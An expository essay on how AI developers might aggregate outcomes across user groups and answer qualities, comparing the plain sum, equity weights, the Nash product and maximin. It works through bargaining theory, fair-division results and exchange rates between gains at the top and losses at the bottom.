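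*Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* argues that the weights could waste resources when agencies apply them to property. Suppose an agency can protect either a $100,000 house whose owner earns twice the median or a $40,000 house whose owner earns half the median. After weighting, the losses come to about $38,000 and $106,000, so the agency protects the cheaper house.

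The same article warns of unequal protection from the risk of death. Richer people will usually pay more for safety. If the amount rose with income exactly as fast as the weight fell, everyone's safety would count equally. OMB assumed that this happens, but the article disputes it on the evidence. If people instead paid in proportion to their income, someone on half the median income would pay half as much as someone on the median but have a weight of 2.6, so protecting the poorer person would count 1.3 times as much.

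An executive order rescinded the 2023 circular and reinstated the 2003 version, according to the economist Kenkel, who had told OMB that its draft departed from standard efficiency-based analysis. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, dates this to January 2025, while *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* dates OMB's rescission to February.

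Economists who oppose weights often say that a government should choose the most efficient projects and help the poor through taxes and benefits. This argument is weaker for an AI developer. If training gives group C seven more requests, the developer can't move any of them to group A. At most it can charge C more and spend the money on another round of training for A, but nothing requires it to.

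### Fixed weights, updated weights and the cycle

Government economists normally compute income weights once, from incomes before the project. That is reasonable for a new road, which barely changes what anyone earns. But a round of training can double a group's level or more, and then the old weights no longer reflect who is badly off. Plan T came first under the fixed weights for this reason.

Recomputing the weights after each plan can make the company cycle through the same plans. Suppose it has carried out plan Q, so the levels are 4, 5 and 10, and is considering plan T, which would change them to 8, 4 and 5.

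| Move | Current weights | Change for A | Change for B | Change for C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Q to T | 1/4, 1/5, 1/10 | +1.00 | −0.20 | −0.50 | **+0.30** |
| From T to Q | 1/8, 1/4, 1/5 | −0.50 | +0.25 | +1.00 | **+0.75** |

The move from Q to T and the move back both look like improvements, so a company that followed the weights would retrain the assistant back and forth indefinitely, recomputing the weights each time. Rank weights of 5, 3 and 1 have the same problem, since the move to T scores +12 and the move back scores +16.

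The cycle appears because the company applies A's weight at level 4 to the whole rise from 4 to 8, when the later gains should count for less. Suppose the company can go halfway, to levels of 6, 4.5 and 7.5. The first half of the move scores +0.15. With weights recomputed at the midpoint, the second half scores −0.11, so the company stops at the midpoint. Smaller steps reduce the error. In the limit, training follows one fixed function of the levels, which for 1/u_i weights is the logarithm of the Nash product. Following a fixed function can't produce a cycle, because the function would have to be higher at T than at Q and also higher at Q than at T. A company that can only make large moves should score whole plans with that function instead of the weights.

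Fixed weights are still useful because a developer can publish them in advance and anyone can check that it applied them. They also suit a contract or law that requires the developer to favour a named group. In that case, though, the group has its weight because of who its members are. A company that justifies the weight by their deprivation should change it when they are no longer deprived.

### Proposals for AI systems

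Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, made an early proposal of this kind. In his design, a powerful AI system predicts what value, from 0 to 1, each living person would assign to a possible future. The system passes each value through a function that rises more and more slowly, and averages the results. The function's slope acts as a weight, so raising a low value adds more to the average than raising a high one by the same amount.

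Hibbard meant this as a compromise between the plain average and maximin. He thought maximin was politically unrealistic, because no society helps only its worst-off members. Maximin also fails when the worst-off person is about to die. If the system counts the dead at zero, nothing it does can raise the minimum. If it leaves them out, letting the most dissatisfied person die may raise the minimum. Hibbard required only that his function be increasing and concave, which leaves open how much priority worse-off people should get.

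Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Building Socially-Equitable Public Models*, trained forecasting models with weights of this type. Their components are organisations that all rely on one shared forecast. The level is a cost called regret, which is how much worse an organisation's decisions turn out than they would have with perfect information, so here a high number is bad. The training procedure minimises

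Σ (average regret of organisation m)^(q+1)

At q = 0 this is a plain sum of regrets. When q is above zero, a small reduction in an organisation's regret counts in proportion to regret^q. At q = 1 an organisation with twice the regret of another gets twice the weight, and at q = 9 it gets 512 times the weight. The weights change as the regrets change, but they come from one fixed function, so they can't produce the cycle between Q and T.

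In one experiment, 50 simulated data centres used a forecast of the carbon emissions from electricity to set their computing capacity. The data centres differed in their workloads and in how sensitive they were to delays. As q rose from 0 to 2 and then to 9, the variance of regret across the data centres fell from 0.0181 to 0.0068 and then to 0.0055. The average regret also fell, from 0.262 to 0.160 and then to 0.144.

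The plain sum minimises average regret by definition, so if training had found the best model at q = 0, no other setting could have had a lower average on the training data. The higher settings probably made the model easier to train, or helped it generalise to the test data, so this result does not show that fairness comes without a trade-off. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they used small models. They also note that an organisation could lie about its costs, and under these weights it would benefit from exaggerating them.

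Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham apply the weights to power instead of welfare. In their design, an AI system tries to keep people able to reach a wide range of goals, without guessing which goals they actually have. A person who can reliably bring about any one of k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power, so two options are worth one bit and eight options are worth three. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, combine these amounts as

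P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power of person h)

where ξ, which must be positive, sets how strongly the system favours the least powerful. They derive this form from a list of axioms, among them the Pigou–Dalton principle and a rule that some losses of power are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up for.

Their formula separates diminishing returns from priority. At ξ = 1, a small gain, such as a slight chance of reaching one more goal, adds four times as many bits for a person with two options as for a person with eight, because of the logarithm. Each bit also counts four times as much for the person with two, because of ξ, so the small gain counts 16 times as much overall. A whole extra option counts only 12 times as much, because adding it lowers the weight faster for the person with two. As a function of the number of options, the formula is the power form with ε = 2,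 and in general ε = 1 + ξ.

At ξ = 1, if one person goes from two options to one, and so loses their last real choice, no gain to a single other person with two options can make up for it. Large gains to two such people can, and a higher ξ raises the number of people needed. Heitzig and Potham admit that this much inequality aversion may seem extreme, and defend it with the idea that everyone has some minimal individual rights.

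Nobody has yet tested the formula in a setting where people compete for the system's help. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) ran an earlier version with ξ = 1 in a small simulated grid. In all five training runs, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a person could pass. But the grid had only one person, so the sum over people had a single term.

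In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) want developers to judge AI systems by how far they improve people's lives. They define total flourishing as F = Σ ω_i F_i, where F_i is the flourishing of person i and ω_i is a "distributional or equity weighting". They give no formula for ω_i, so it could be any of the four forms or a constant. They then expand F into a sum over six dimensions of wellbeing (physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary), and reuse the same symbol for society's preferences among the dimensions rather than for weights on people.

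Suppose two people are each scored out of ten on two dimensions, financial and emotional. In one society, the first person scores 9 on both and the second scores 1 on both. In another, the first person scores 9 financially and 1 emotionally, and the second scores the reverse. Both societies average 5 on each dimension, so they get the same total under any set of weights on the dimensions. Weighting people by deprivation would give more weight to the person in the first society who scores 1 on both.

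Ruan and colleagues add two limits to the weighted sum. They would scale up a system only if no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold and no substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss. In their illustration, a company introduces AI and gets 15% more output and 12% fewer errors, while its workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. The company would have to redesign the project, whatever its weighted sum. The protection for the badly-off comes from these limits, which apply even if every ω_i is equal. Ruan and colleagues also say that the weights are uncalibrated and that their measure isn't ready to be used as a reward function.

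### Do qualities have claims?

Adler's argument needs someone who can have a claim. Group A's members have one, because they lose out if the company trains for C instead. Conciseness has no claim, because a low score can't wrong it. If an assistant scores 9 out of 10 for correctness and 3 for conciseness, a weight of 1/u_i makes a small gain in conciseness count three times as much as the same gain in correctness, and fairness gives no reason for that.

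When the qualities all describe answers to the same user, the trade-off is within one person's life, where Otsuka and Voorhoeve think priority should not apply. A user who would accept longer answers in return for fewer errors has no complaint if the developer makes that trade.

Diminishing returns apply to the qualities of an answer as well as to people. Making an unreadable answer slightly clearer may help a user far more than polishing one that is already clear. Qualities can also depend on each other, since a correct answer is of little use if nobody can follow it. These are good reasons for a weight that rises as a score falls, but they depend on what users get out of answers, which a developer can check by asking users or watching what they do. Impartiality requires the same curve for every person, but not for every quality. The right curve may be steep for clarity and nearly flat for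 conciseness, and correctness may deserve a larger weight than conciseness at every level.

Some quality scores, however, are proxies for the interests of particular people. A safety score may reflect harm to third parties who never use the assistant, and a score for answering in the user's own language matters most to people who read only that language. A low score then indicates that someone has a claim, but the score also covers other people. If the developer can directly measure how well the assistant serves those with the claim, it can make that measure a component and apply the equity weight to it.

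## The case for the Nash product

A designer of equity weights has to choose how steeply the weights rise as welfare falls, and the argument from claims doesn't determine the choice. The Nash product fixes the steepness at ε = 1, but its defenders mostly start from a doubt about measurement rather than from how much priority the badly-off deserve. If nobody can say how one person's unit of welfare compares with another's, an aggregator should not depend on that comparison, and under fairly mild conditions the Nash product is the only one that doesn't.

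### A bargain between two people

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash 1950) asks what two rational people should each expect to get from a bargain. Nash gave each person a utility scale based on choices between lotteries, the kind Harsanyi later used. Such a scale has no natural zero or unit. Nash set the zero at the disagreement point, which is what each person gets if they fail to agree, and left the unit arbitrary, so doubling all of one person's numbers doesn't change the bargain.

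Nash assumed that the available pairs of utilities form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two available pairs is also available. The bargainers can reach those points by tossing a suitably biased coin to choose between two agreements. Nash imposed three conditions. The bargainers never settle on an agreement if another would be better for both. If their situations are symmetric, they gain equally, which Nash took to express equal bargaining skill. If some of the agreements they would not have chosen become unavailable, they still make the same choice, a condition economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

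The only solution that meets these conditions is the agreement with the largest product of gains. To prove this, Nash chose units so that each person gains 1 at that agreement. No available pair of gains can then add up to more than 2, because a small step towards such a pair would raise the product above 1. He then enlarged the set of options to a symmetric set in which still no pair adds up to more than 2. In this larger set, the bargainers must choose (1, 1) to satisfy symmetry and mutual benefit. Returning to the original set removes only options they didn't choose, so they still choose (1, 1).

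Nash's example is a swap between Bill and Jack, who own nine small goods between them and have no money. The product of their gains is highest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so if Bill kept it, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18. But their gains would then be 14 and 4, and the product would fall to 56. Handing over the ball reduces Bill's gain by a seventh and raises Jack's by a quarter, which is why the product favors it.

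The totals of 17 and 18 mean little here, because the units are arbitrary. If Jack's numbers were all ten times as large, they would represent the same preferences, but maximizing the plain sum would require Bill to give up all five of his goods and receive at most the pen. Maximizing the Nash product would still lead to the same swap.

### From bargains to social welfare

Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, turned Nash's solution into a way of ranking outcomes for a whole society. They replaced the disagreement point with an "origin", an outcome that is one of the worst for every member. They listed criteria for a reasonable social welfare function and proved that the product satisfies them. The zero in the three-plan example, an assistant that handles no request well, is closer to their origin than to a disagreement point, since the groups aren't bargaining.

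*Cardinal Welfarism*, a textbook chapter by Moulin, shows which conditions lead to the product. It starts with rankings that are continuous, don't depend on who is who and count every gain as an improvement. If a person whose level is the same under two options has no influence on which ranks higher, the aggregator must be a sum of the form Σ g(u_i), with the same function g for everyone. If multiplying everybody's levels by the same number also never changes the ranking, g must be a power or a logarithm. The Pigou–Dalton principle then leaves only the family with parameter ε, because it rules out powers above 1, such as the square, under which it would be better to give everything to one person.

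Moulin then strengthens the condition on units by requiring that the ranking stay the same when just one person's levels are multiplied by some number. Only the Nash product meets this condition. In the three-plan example, suppose the company tests group A on sixty requests and the other groups on twenty, and forgets to convert, so that A's levels triple.

| | Plan P | Plan Q | Plan T |
|---|---|---|---|
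| Plain sum, A scored out of 20 | **24** | 19 | 17 |
| Plain sum, A scored out of 60 | 28 | 27 | **33** |
| Nash product, A scored out of 20 | 170 | **200** | 160 |
| Nash product, A scored out of 60 | 510 | **600** | 480 |

The mistake changes the top-ranked plan under the plain sum from P to T. It triples every plan's Nash product, so Q still ranks first under that rule. For any ε other than 1, the mistake multiplies A's term by 3^(1−ε), so A counts for more relative to B and C if ε is below 1 and for less if it is above 1.

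The plain sum, in turn, is the only such rule whose ranking never changes when someone adds a constant to one person's levels. A developer therefore has a reason to add the levels if they trust only the units, and to multiply them if they trust only the zero points.

Moulin's example of a shared radio shows why the second property matters when people report their own preferences. Suppose ten people share a gym radio, and five like only the rock station, three only jazz and two only news. If hearing their preferred station is worth 1 to everyone, maximizing the plain sum means playing rock all day, while maximin gives each station a third of the time. Maximizing the Nash product gives rock 50% of the time, jazz 30% and news 20%, in proportion to the number of fans. Under the plain sum, a jazz fan could gain by claiming to love jazz a hundred times as much as the others love rock. Under maximin,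 people gain by understating their enjoyment. Neither lie changes the division that maximizes the Nash product, although a person can still manipulate it by lying about their zero point.

The Nash product also gives more to people who are easy to please. In another version of the example, two people each like only their own station, while the other three each like two of the remaining three stations. Under maximin, everyone hears a station they like 28.6% of the time. Under the plain sum, the two with narrow tastes never hear one they like. Under the Nash product, each station plays a fifth of the time, so those two hear a station they like 20% of the time and the other three do 40% of the time.

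### Proportional changes

Weights of 1/u_i that are updated as u_i changes lead to the Nash product because the derivative of log u_i is 1/u_i. A small training step changes the sum of the logarithms by about Σ (change in u_i)/u_i, which is the sum of the components' proportional changes.

The same arithmetic identifies the best point. If the available levels form a convex set and u* has the highest Nash product, then every other available v satisfies

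Σ (v_i − u_i*) / u_i* ≤ 0

In words, no move away from u* brings percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) notes that network engineers call this proportional fairness. Suppose instead that the proportional changes from u* to some v had a positive sum. Convexity lets the planner move a tiny part of the way towards v, and for such a small step the sum of the logarithms changes by approximately the sum of the proportional changes. The Nash product would rise, so u* couldn't have been the best point. Nash's proof used the two-person case, where both gains equal 1 at u* and no available pair adds up to more than 2.

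The condition can fail when there are only a few separate options. Plan Q has the highest Nash product of the three plans, so moving to P or T lowers the product. But moving from Q to P halves A's level and raises C's by 70%, so the percentage changes sum to +20%, and moving from Q to T gives a sum of +30%. Unlike a sum of logarithmic changes, a sum of percentages is misleading for changes this large because it doesn't account for the 100% gain needed to undo a 50% loss.

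The company could make its options convex by keeping several trained models and sending each request to one of them at random. This assumes it can't tell which group a request comes from, since otherwise it would give each group its best model. The highest Nash product comes from using P for about 54% of requests and T for the rest. The groups' levels are then 4.7, 4.5 and 11.5, and the product is 248, against 200 for Q alone. Switching entirely from this mixture to P changes the three levels by −58%, +10% and +48%, which add up to zero. The changes also add up to zero for a switch to T, and to −19% for a switch to Q. A developer who can deploy only one model has no guarantee that the changes from the option with the highest product will add up to zero or less, and should compare the products themselves.

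### Dividing indivisible goods

Much of the Nash product's present reputation comes from research on dividing goods, such as an inheritance. When people can split every good, and a share of a good is worth that share of its value, maximising the Nash product gives the same allocation as a market in which everyone has the same budget. This allocation is envy-free, meaning that nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own, because each person could have bought anyone else's bundle.

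If two heirs inherit a single sofa and only one can have it, envy is unavoidable. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good. Ana may envy Ben, but only if removing a single good from his bundle would end her envy. They prove that an allocation that maximises the Nash product always meets this standard and is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other allocation would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

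For the proof, suppose Ana values her own bundle at 4 and Ben's at 9, and would still envy Ben if any one good were removed from his bundle. Pick the good in Ben's bundle with the highest ratio of Ana's value to Ben's, and suppose she values it at 3, a third of what she thinks his whole bundle is worth. Because the good was chosen this way, it makes up at most a third of the bundle's value to Ben. Moving it to Ana multiplies her bundle's value by 7/4 and leaves Ben with at least 2/3 of his, so the product rises by at least a sixth. The original allocation therefore didn't have the highest product. The same steps work for any numbers.

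In 2016 a user complained to Spliddit, a non-profit website for dividing goods, that it had divided five equally valuable goods among three people by giving three to one person and one to each of the others. Giving two people two goods each and the third person one has the same total and the same minimum, so the plain sum and maximin rank the two divisions equally. The Nash product is higher for the second division, at 4 rather than 3. Spliddit adopted the Nash product that May.

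Caragiannis and colleagues also compared what each person received with their "maximin share", the value that person could secure by dividing the goods into as many bundles as there are people and taking the last one left. With three people, maximizing the product guarantees everyone at least half of this share. In more than 95% of 1,281 real divisions from Spliddit, it gave everyone the full share, and nobody got less than three quarters in any of them.

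Other procedures can limit envy too. If people take turns choosing, the outcome is envy-free up to one good, though it may not be Pareto optimal. Suksompong (2022), in *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods*, points to a more complicated procedure that achieves both, but proves that among rules that maximise a sum Σ g(u_i), only the Nash product always achieves both. Yuen and Suksompong (2023), in *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare*, extend this to rules that maximise any function of the levels. Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, consider a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to k goods. They show that for every fixed k, only the product guarantees this among functions that are continuous and strictly increasing in positive levels.

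Suppose a developer has thirty hours of specialist time to divide between two new groups, D and E, who both start at zero. Each hour adds 4 points to D's level or 1 point to E's.

| Aggregator | Hours for D | Hours for E |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (ε = 0) | 30 | 0 |
| ε = 0.5 | 24 | 6 |
| Nash product (ε = 1) | 15 | 15 |
| ε = 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Maximin | 6 | 24 |

At ε = 0.5, E would envy D until D lost 18 hours. With sixty hours to divide, D would have to lose 36. The number grows with the total, so no fixed k is large enough for every total. Only the Nash product gives a division that doesn't depend on how many more points an hour adds for D.

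This argument won't persuade a utilitarian. In a test of envy-freeness, each group values both bundles on its own scale, so D's points are never compared with E's. Unsurprisingly, the winning rule doesn't compare them either. If D does gain four times as much welfare from an hour as E, the equal split wastes a lot of welfare. Someone who gives priority to the worse off will also object, because the split leaves E with a quarter of D's level.

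The results also depend on assumptions that often don't hold in training. Caragiannis and colleagues assume that the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods. Without this assumption, the product can fail the standard, and for some kinds of preferences, sometimes no allocation is both envy-free up to one good and Pareto optimal. Finding the allocation that maximizes the product is computationally hard, and an approximate maximum may not keep the guarantees. The uniqueness result is also limited, since *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* (Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, 2024) shows that several other rules ensure envy-freeness up to one good when all values are whole numbers.

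The theorems apply most directly when a developer divides a resource among groups and only one group can use each share, as with hours spent collecting data in each group's language. But with a shared model, the same change can help A and hurt C, and neither group has a bundle for the other to envy. Work on public decisions of this kind has found weaker guarantees for the product.

### Fairness and efficiency together

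Many writers, including Moulin, describe the Nash product as a compromise between the plain sum and maximin. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, think this description is misleading. To trade efficiency for fairness, a planner must be able to add up people's welfare and measure how much a fairer outcome reduces the total. If people's welfare scales have no common unit, there is no total to reduce. Elokda and colleagues argue that the product then expresses fairness and efficiency jointly.

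One example is access to a motorway's priority lanes, with one place a day and two drivers. Ann is in a hurry on half of all days, when the place is worth 2 to her. Ben is in a hurry one day in ten, when it is worth 10 to him. Neither needs it otherwise, so each would average 1 a day without competition. If the days they are in a hurry are independent, both want the place on 5% of days. Giving it to Ben on those days costs Ann a tenth of her average, while giving it to Ann costs Ben half of his. The product of their averages is 0.9 if Ben gets the place and 0.5 if Ann does, so Ben gets it. This looks efficient, because his trips are more urgent relative to his own other days, and it looks fair, because he asks for the place so rarely. If Ann multiplied all her numbers by a hundred, maximising the plain sum would give her the place on every contested day, but maximising the product would still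 give it to Ben.

Elokda and colleagues support the claim with a result from social choice theory. It concerns a planner who respects unanimous preferences, ranks any two options using only people's utilities in those options, and does not compare units of utility between people. If the planner has a benchmark outcome from which to measure each person's gains, the Nash product is the only rule that meets these requirements. Without a benchmark, no rule meets them all.

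The claim is justified only if it is right to refuse to compare benefits across groups. A request that the assistant handles well may be worth about the same whichever group makes it. If so, a company that chooses plan Q over plan P gives up five handled requests for a fairer distribution, whatever it calls the rule.

Qualities of an answer suit the argument better, because points of accuracy and points of formatting have no common unit. A sum of the two depends on the ranges that engineers happened to choose, as in the tool-use reward. Multiplying every formatting score by five could change how a sum ranks answers, but not how a product ranks them. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a practical advantage, since developers don't have to tune the scales of the rewards against each other. This argument doesn't require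 qualities to have claims. However, the product treats a 10% gain in brevity as equal to a 10% gain in correctness, so a developer who disagrees needs weights.

### Weights as exponents

The obvious way to weight a product doesn't work. Patel (2018), in *Fairness for Whom?*, applies the Nash product to decisions such as bank loans, with the bank and the applicants as components, and multiplies each utility by a weight:

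W = Π (w_i × u_i)

The weight is meant to be larger for people on low incomes, but the weights factor out of the product, giving W = (Π w_i) × (Π u_i). Patel compares W if the bank lends with W if it refuses. Both values contain the same factor Π w_i, so the weights can't change which is larger, as long as they don't depend on the decision. They do change the size of the difference, which Patel's method uses when it adjusts a prediction, but doubling the bank's weight has the same effect on that difference as doubling a poor applicant's.

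In the three-plan example, giving A a weight of 5 in this way multiplies every plan's product by five, so Q still comes first. To have any effect on the order, the weights have to be exponents:

W = Π u_i^(w_i), or equivalently Σ w_i log u_i

When the Nash product raises each component's level u_i to an exponent w_i, a small gain for component i counts in proportion to w_i/u_i. Elokda and colleagues use weights this way, for instance to give emergency workers more access to the fast lanes than other drivers. With an exponent of 2 for A and 1 for the others, P scores 340, Q scores 800 and T scores 1,280, so T comes first. A keeps the same exponent whatever its level, so, like the fixed weights, the exponent can favour a plan that leaves A best off.

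Exponents can account for differences in group size, since an exponent of 2 has the same effect as counting a group twice. If C had twice as many members as A or B, and the company wanted the product over individual users, it would square C's level. P would then score 2,890, Q 2,000 and T 800, so the company would carry out P.

### Should bargaining strength count?

The Nash solution gives more to a party with a stronger fallback, which isn't obviously fair. Suppose groups A and C have ten points to divide. If both get nothing without an agreement, the solution gives them 5 each. If C could get 4 points elsewhere, the solution gives A 3 and C 7, because it counts only C's gain above 4. Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* that dividing things by threat advantage is not a conception of justice.

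Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Suppose two people divide $90. One person's utility is proportional to the amount they receive, and the other, who is more cautious, has utility equal to its square root. The Nash solution gives them $60 and $30, because the square root puts an exponent of one half on the cautious person's share in the product. This may well predict how a negotiation would end, but caution seems a poor reason to give someone less.

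Defenders can answer the complaint about fallbacks by dropping the bargaining interpretation. Nakamura and Kaneko measure everyone's welfare from a state that is among the worst for all of them, so nobody benefits from having a better fallback. The complaint about risk doesn't arise if the levels are counts of handled requests rather than utilities inferred from gambles. Both answers give up Nash's original justification, so defenders then have to use the welfare axioms to justify the product.

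Independence of irrelevant alternatives is more controversial in bargaining than in planning. Suppose groups A and C are dividing ten points, and C learns that it can never receive more than 5. Nash's solution still gives each group 5, which is the most C could ever get but only half of A's maximum. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of axioms leads to a unique solution in which both parties get the same fraction of their largest possible gain. In this example, their solution gives A about 6.7 points and C about 3.3.

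*Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) argues that relaxing the independence condition makes sense if the solution is supposed to reflect bargaining power, but that criticism of the condition loses its force once a welfare function is given. Scale invariance is then the doubtful condition. A training objective is a given welfare function, and any rule that maximises one satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. So the main question for a developer is whether to ignore the components' units.

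### When the units mean something

The Nash product ignores units, which protects a developer from bad measurements but also discards the information in good ones. If one patient's treatment ends severe pain and another's ends a mild itch, and both start from zero, the product divides a scarce medicine between them as though they had the same amount at stake.

Moulin thinks the right rule depends on what the numbers stand for. Proportional shares suit a radio because musical taste is subjective and hard to compare. Suppose, though, that three boats are sinking, with 50, 30 and 20 people aboard, and a rescuer can reach only one. To maximise the product of everyone's chances of survival, the rescuer would choose the boats with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, saving 38 people on average. Going to the largest boat saves 50, and Moulin finds it hard to imagine a rescuer hesitating to do so.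 If the radio carries news from each listener's home town, which he treats as a need, equal time for every town seems right, however many listeners come from each.

Someone who trusts comparisons of welfare units between people can still choose the Nash product as a moderate form of priority for the worse off. But the uniqueness theorems don't support that choice, because they depend on not comparing units. An ε of 1 needs the same kind of defence as 0.8 or 1.3, based on how much people think a gain should count at each level of welfare.

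## How far gains at the top can offset losses at the bottom

A value of ε such as 0.8 or 1.3 is easier to judge when expressed as an exchange rate, the most points a planner would take from the best-off component to add one point to the worst-off. The plain sum, equity weights, the Nash product and maximin imply very different rates, and much of the disagreement between their defenders is about which rate is right.

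### Moving points downwards

The Pigou–Dalton principle, or transfer principle, favours moving points from a better-off component to a worse-off one, as long as the first doesn't end up below the second. Sattinger (2019) credits it to Pigou in 1912 and Dalton in 1920. An aggregator satisfies the principle strictly if such a transfer always raises the score, and weakly if the transfer never lowers it.

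| Aggregator | Score after the transfer |
|---|---|
| Sum of squared levels | Falls |
| Plain sum | Stays the same |
| Maximin | Rises if the receiver alone was lowest, otherwise stays the same |
| Any finite ε above zero, including the Nash product | Rises |
| Rank weights that fall at every rank | Rises |
| Fixed weights | Rises or falls, depending on who has which weight |

(For the Nash product, no component can be at zero, or the product is zero before and after.)

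The plain sum and maximin both meet the principle only weakly, because the sum doesn't depend on who holds the points and maximin depends only on the lowest level.

Fixed weights satisfy the principle only while worse-off groups have the larger weights. With weights of 1/2, 1/5 and 1/10 for groups A, B and C, a transfer to A is an improvement when A is worst off. But once A has reached 8 and B is at 4, moving a point from B to A still raises the weighted total by 0.3, even though B is already worse off than A.

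A more sophisticated rule can fail too. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, propose that developers build fairness into AI systems by maximising a social welfare function. Besides the ε family, they discuss a function by Hooker and Williams that mixes maximin with the plain sum:

W = (n − 1)Δ + Σ max(u_i − Δ, lowest level)

Here n is the number of components, and any component within Δ of the lowest level gets special priority. Suppose the levels are 2, 5 and 10 and Δ is 4. The first two components both count as 2 and the third counts as 6. Adding the constant (n − 1)Δ, which is 8, gives a W of 18. If the planner moves a point from the third component to the second, the third counts as 5 but the second still counts as 2, so W falls to 17. Chen and Hooker point out that this happens because only the lowest level matters within the priority band.

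### The leaky bucket

The transfer principle applies when every point taken from one component reaches another. But when a company moves training effort from group C's language to group A's, C may lose a full point while A gains only a fraction of one.

The economist Arthur Okun asked in 1975 how much waste of this kind people would accept in taxation. *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency* (Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan, 2017) retells his example, in which one family earns $45,000 and four earn $5,000 each. The government takes $4,000 from the rich family for the other four, but some of it is lost to administrative costs and weaker incentives to work. Okun would have accepted a loss of up to 60%, at which each poor family would get $400 instead of $1,000.

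The ε family gives a formula for the largest acceptable leak. Suppose the worse-off component is at level u and the better-off one is r times higher, at ru. The planner takes a small amount t from the better-off component, and a share b leaks away. Since a small gain at level u counts in proportion to u^(−ε), the transfer raises W if

(1 − b) × t × u^(−ε) > t × (ru)^(−ε)

Dividing both sides by t × u^(−ε) leaves 1 − b > r^(−ε), so the planner accepts any leak below

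1 − r^(−ε)

| How many times better off the giver is (r) | Plain sum (ε = 0) | ε = 0.5 | Nash product (ε = 1) | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 0% | 55% | 80% | 96% |
| 10 | 0% | 68% | 90% | 99% |
| 25 | 0% | 80% | 96% | 99.8% |

Under maximin, the planner accepts any leak below 100% if the receiver alone is lowest.

If C is at 10 and A is at 2, the ratio r is 5. A change that lowers C by one point and raises A by 0.3 has a leak of 70%. It raises the Nash product from 20 to 20.7, so a company that maximises the product would make the change. A company using an ε of 0.5 would refuse it.

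The formula is only approximate for a transfer as large as Okun's, but Gaspar and colleagues solve the full equation and find that his answer implies an ε of about 0.43. Under the Nash product of incomes, each poor family would need to receive only about $118 of its $1,000, and at ε = 2 only about $14. A utilitarian who thinks welfare is the logarithm of income would also accept $118, without giving any priority to the worse off.

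Thinking about leaks helps show when a value of ε is too high. According to *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021), Atkinson used the same thought experiment in his original work on measuring inequality, yet even professional economists continue to report results for quite inappropriate values. At ε = 2, a planner would accept losing 99.8% of a small transfer if the giver had 25 times as much as the receiver. Someone who finds that absurd should choose a lower ε.

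The leak formula works for a welfare function, which rises when anyone gains, but not for a measure of inequality alone. Lasso de la Vega and Seidl (2007), in *The Impossibility of a Just Pigouvian*, prove that no inequality measure can satisfy the transfer principle and also keep the largest acceptable leak between 0% and 100% of the transfer. The leak could pass 100% because, on many measures, inequality falls when a component at 10 loses a point and another stays at 2, even though nobody gains. Every aggregator with a finite ε counts this change as a loss.

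If the leak stays constant, the formula also implies that the planner should stop transfers once the better-off component is only (1 − b)^(−1/ε) times as well off as the other. With a leak of half, that ratio is 4 at ε = 0.5, 2 under the Nash product and 1.4 at ε = 2. The planner makes no transfers under the plain sum, and continues until the two components are equal under maximin.

### Making up for a loss at the bottom

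The exchange rate also determines when gains to the better-off can justify a loss to the worst-off. Suppose A falls from 2 to 1. The middle column of the table shows how high a single group at 10 would have to rise to offset the loss. The last column shows how many groups at 10 would be needed if each gained 10%.

| Aggregator | One group must rise from 10 to | Groups at 10 that must each gain 10% |
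|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 11 | 1 |
| ε = 0.5 | 12.8 | 3 |
| Nash product | 20 | 8 |
| ε = 2 | No level is high enough | 55 |
| Maximin | No level is high enough | No number is enough |

Only proportional changes matter under the Nash product, so doubling C's level offsets halving A's. Eight gains of 10% would also offset it, because together they multiply the product by 2.14. Seven would multiply it by only 1.95, just short of the factor of 2 needed.

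The Nash product gives large gains at the top less weight than the sum does, but it doesn't limit the losses they can offset. If A's score fell to a hundredth of its level, a hundredfold rise in another group's score would make up for it. A ceiling on scores does limit these losses. If scores can't exceed 20, C can at most double from 10, so C's gain alone can't offset a fall in A from 2 to below 1. But B could also quadruple from 5 to 20, and the two gains together could offset a fall in A to 0.25.

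When ε is above 1, even an infinite gain to one group adds only a finite amount to W. At ε = 2, A's fall from 2 to 1 lowers W by 0.5, while a group that starts at 10 can never add more than 0.1. One such group therefore can't offset A's loss, but moderate gains to many such groups can. A higher ε only raises the number of groups needed. At ε = 10, about 1.7 billion groups at level 10 would each have to gain 10%.

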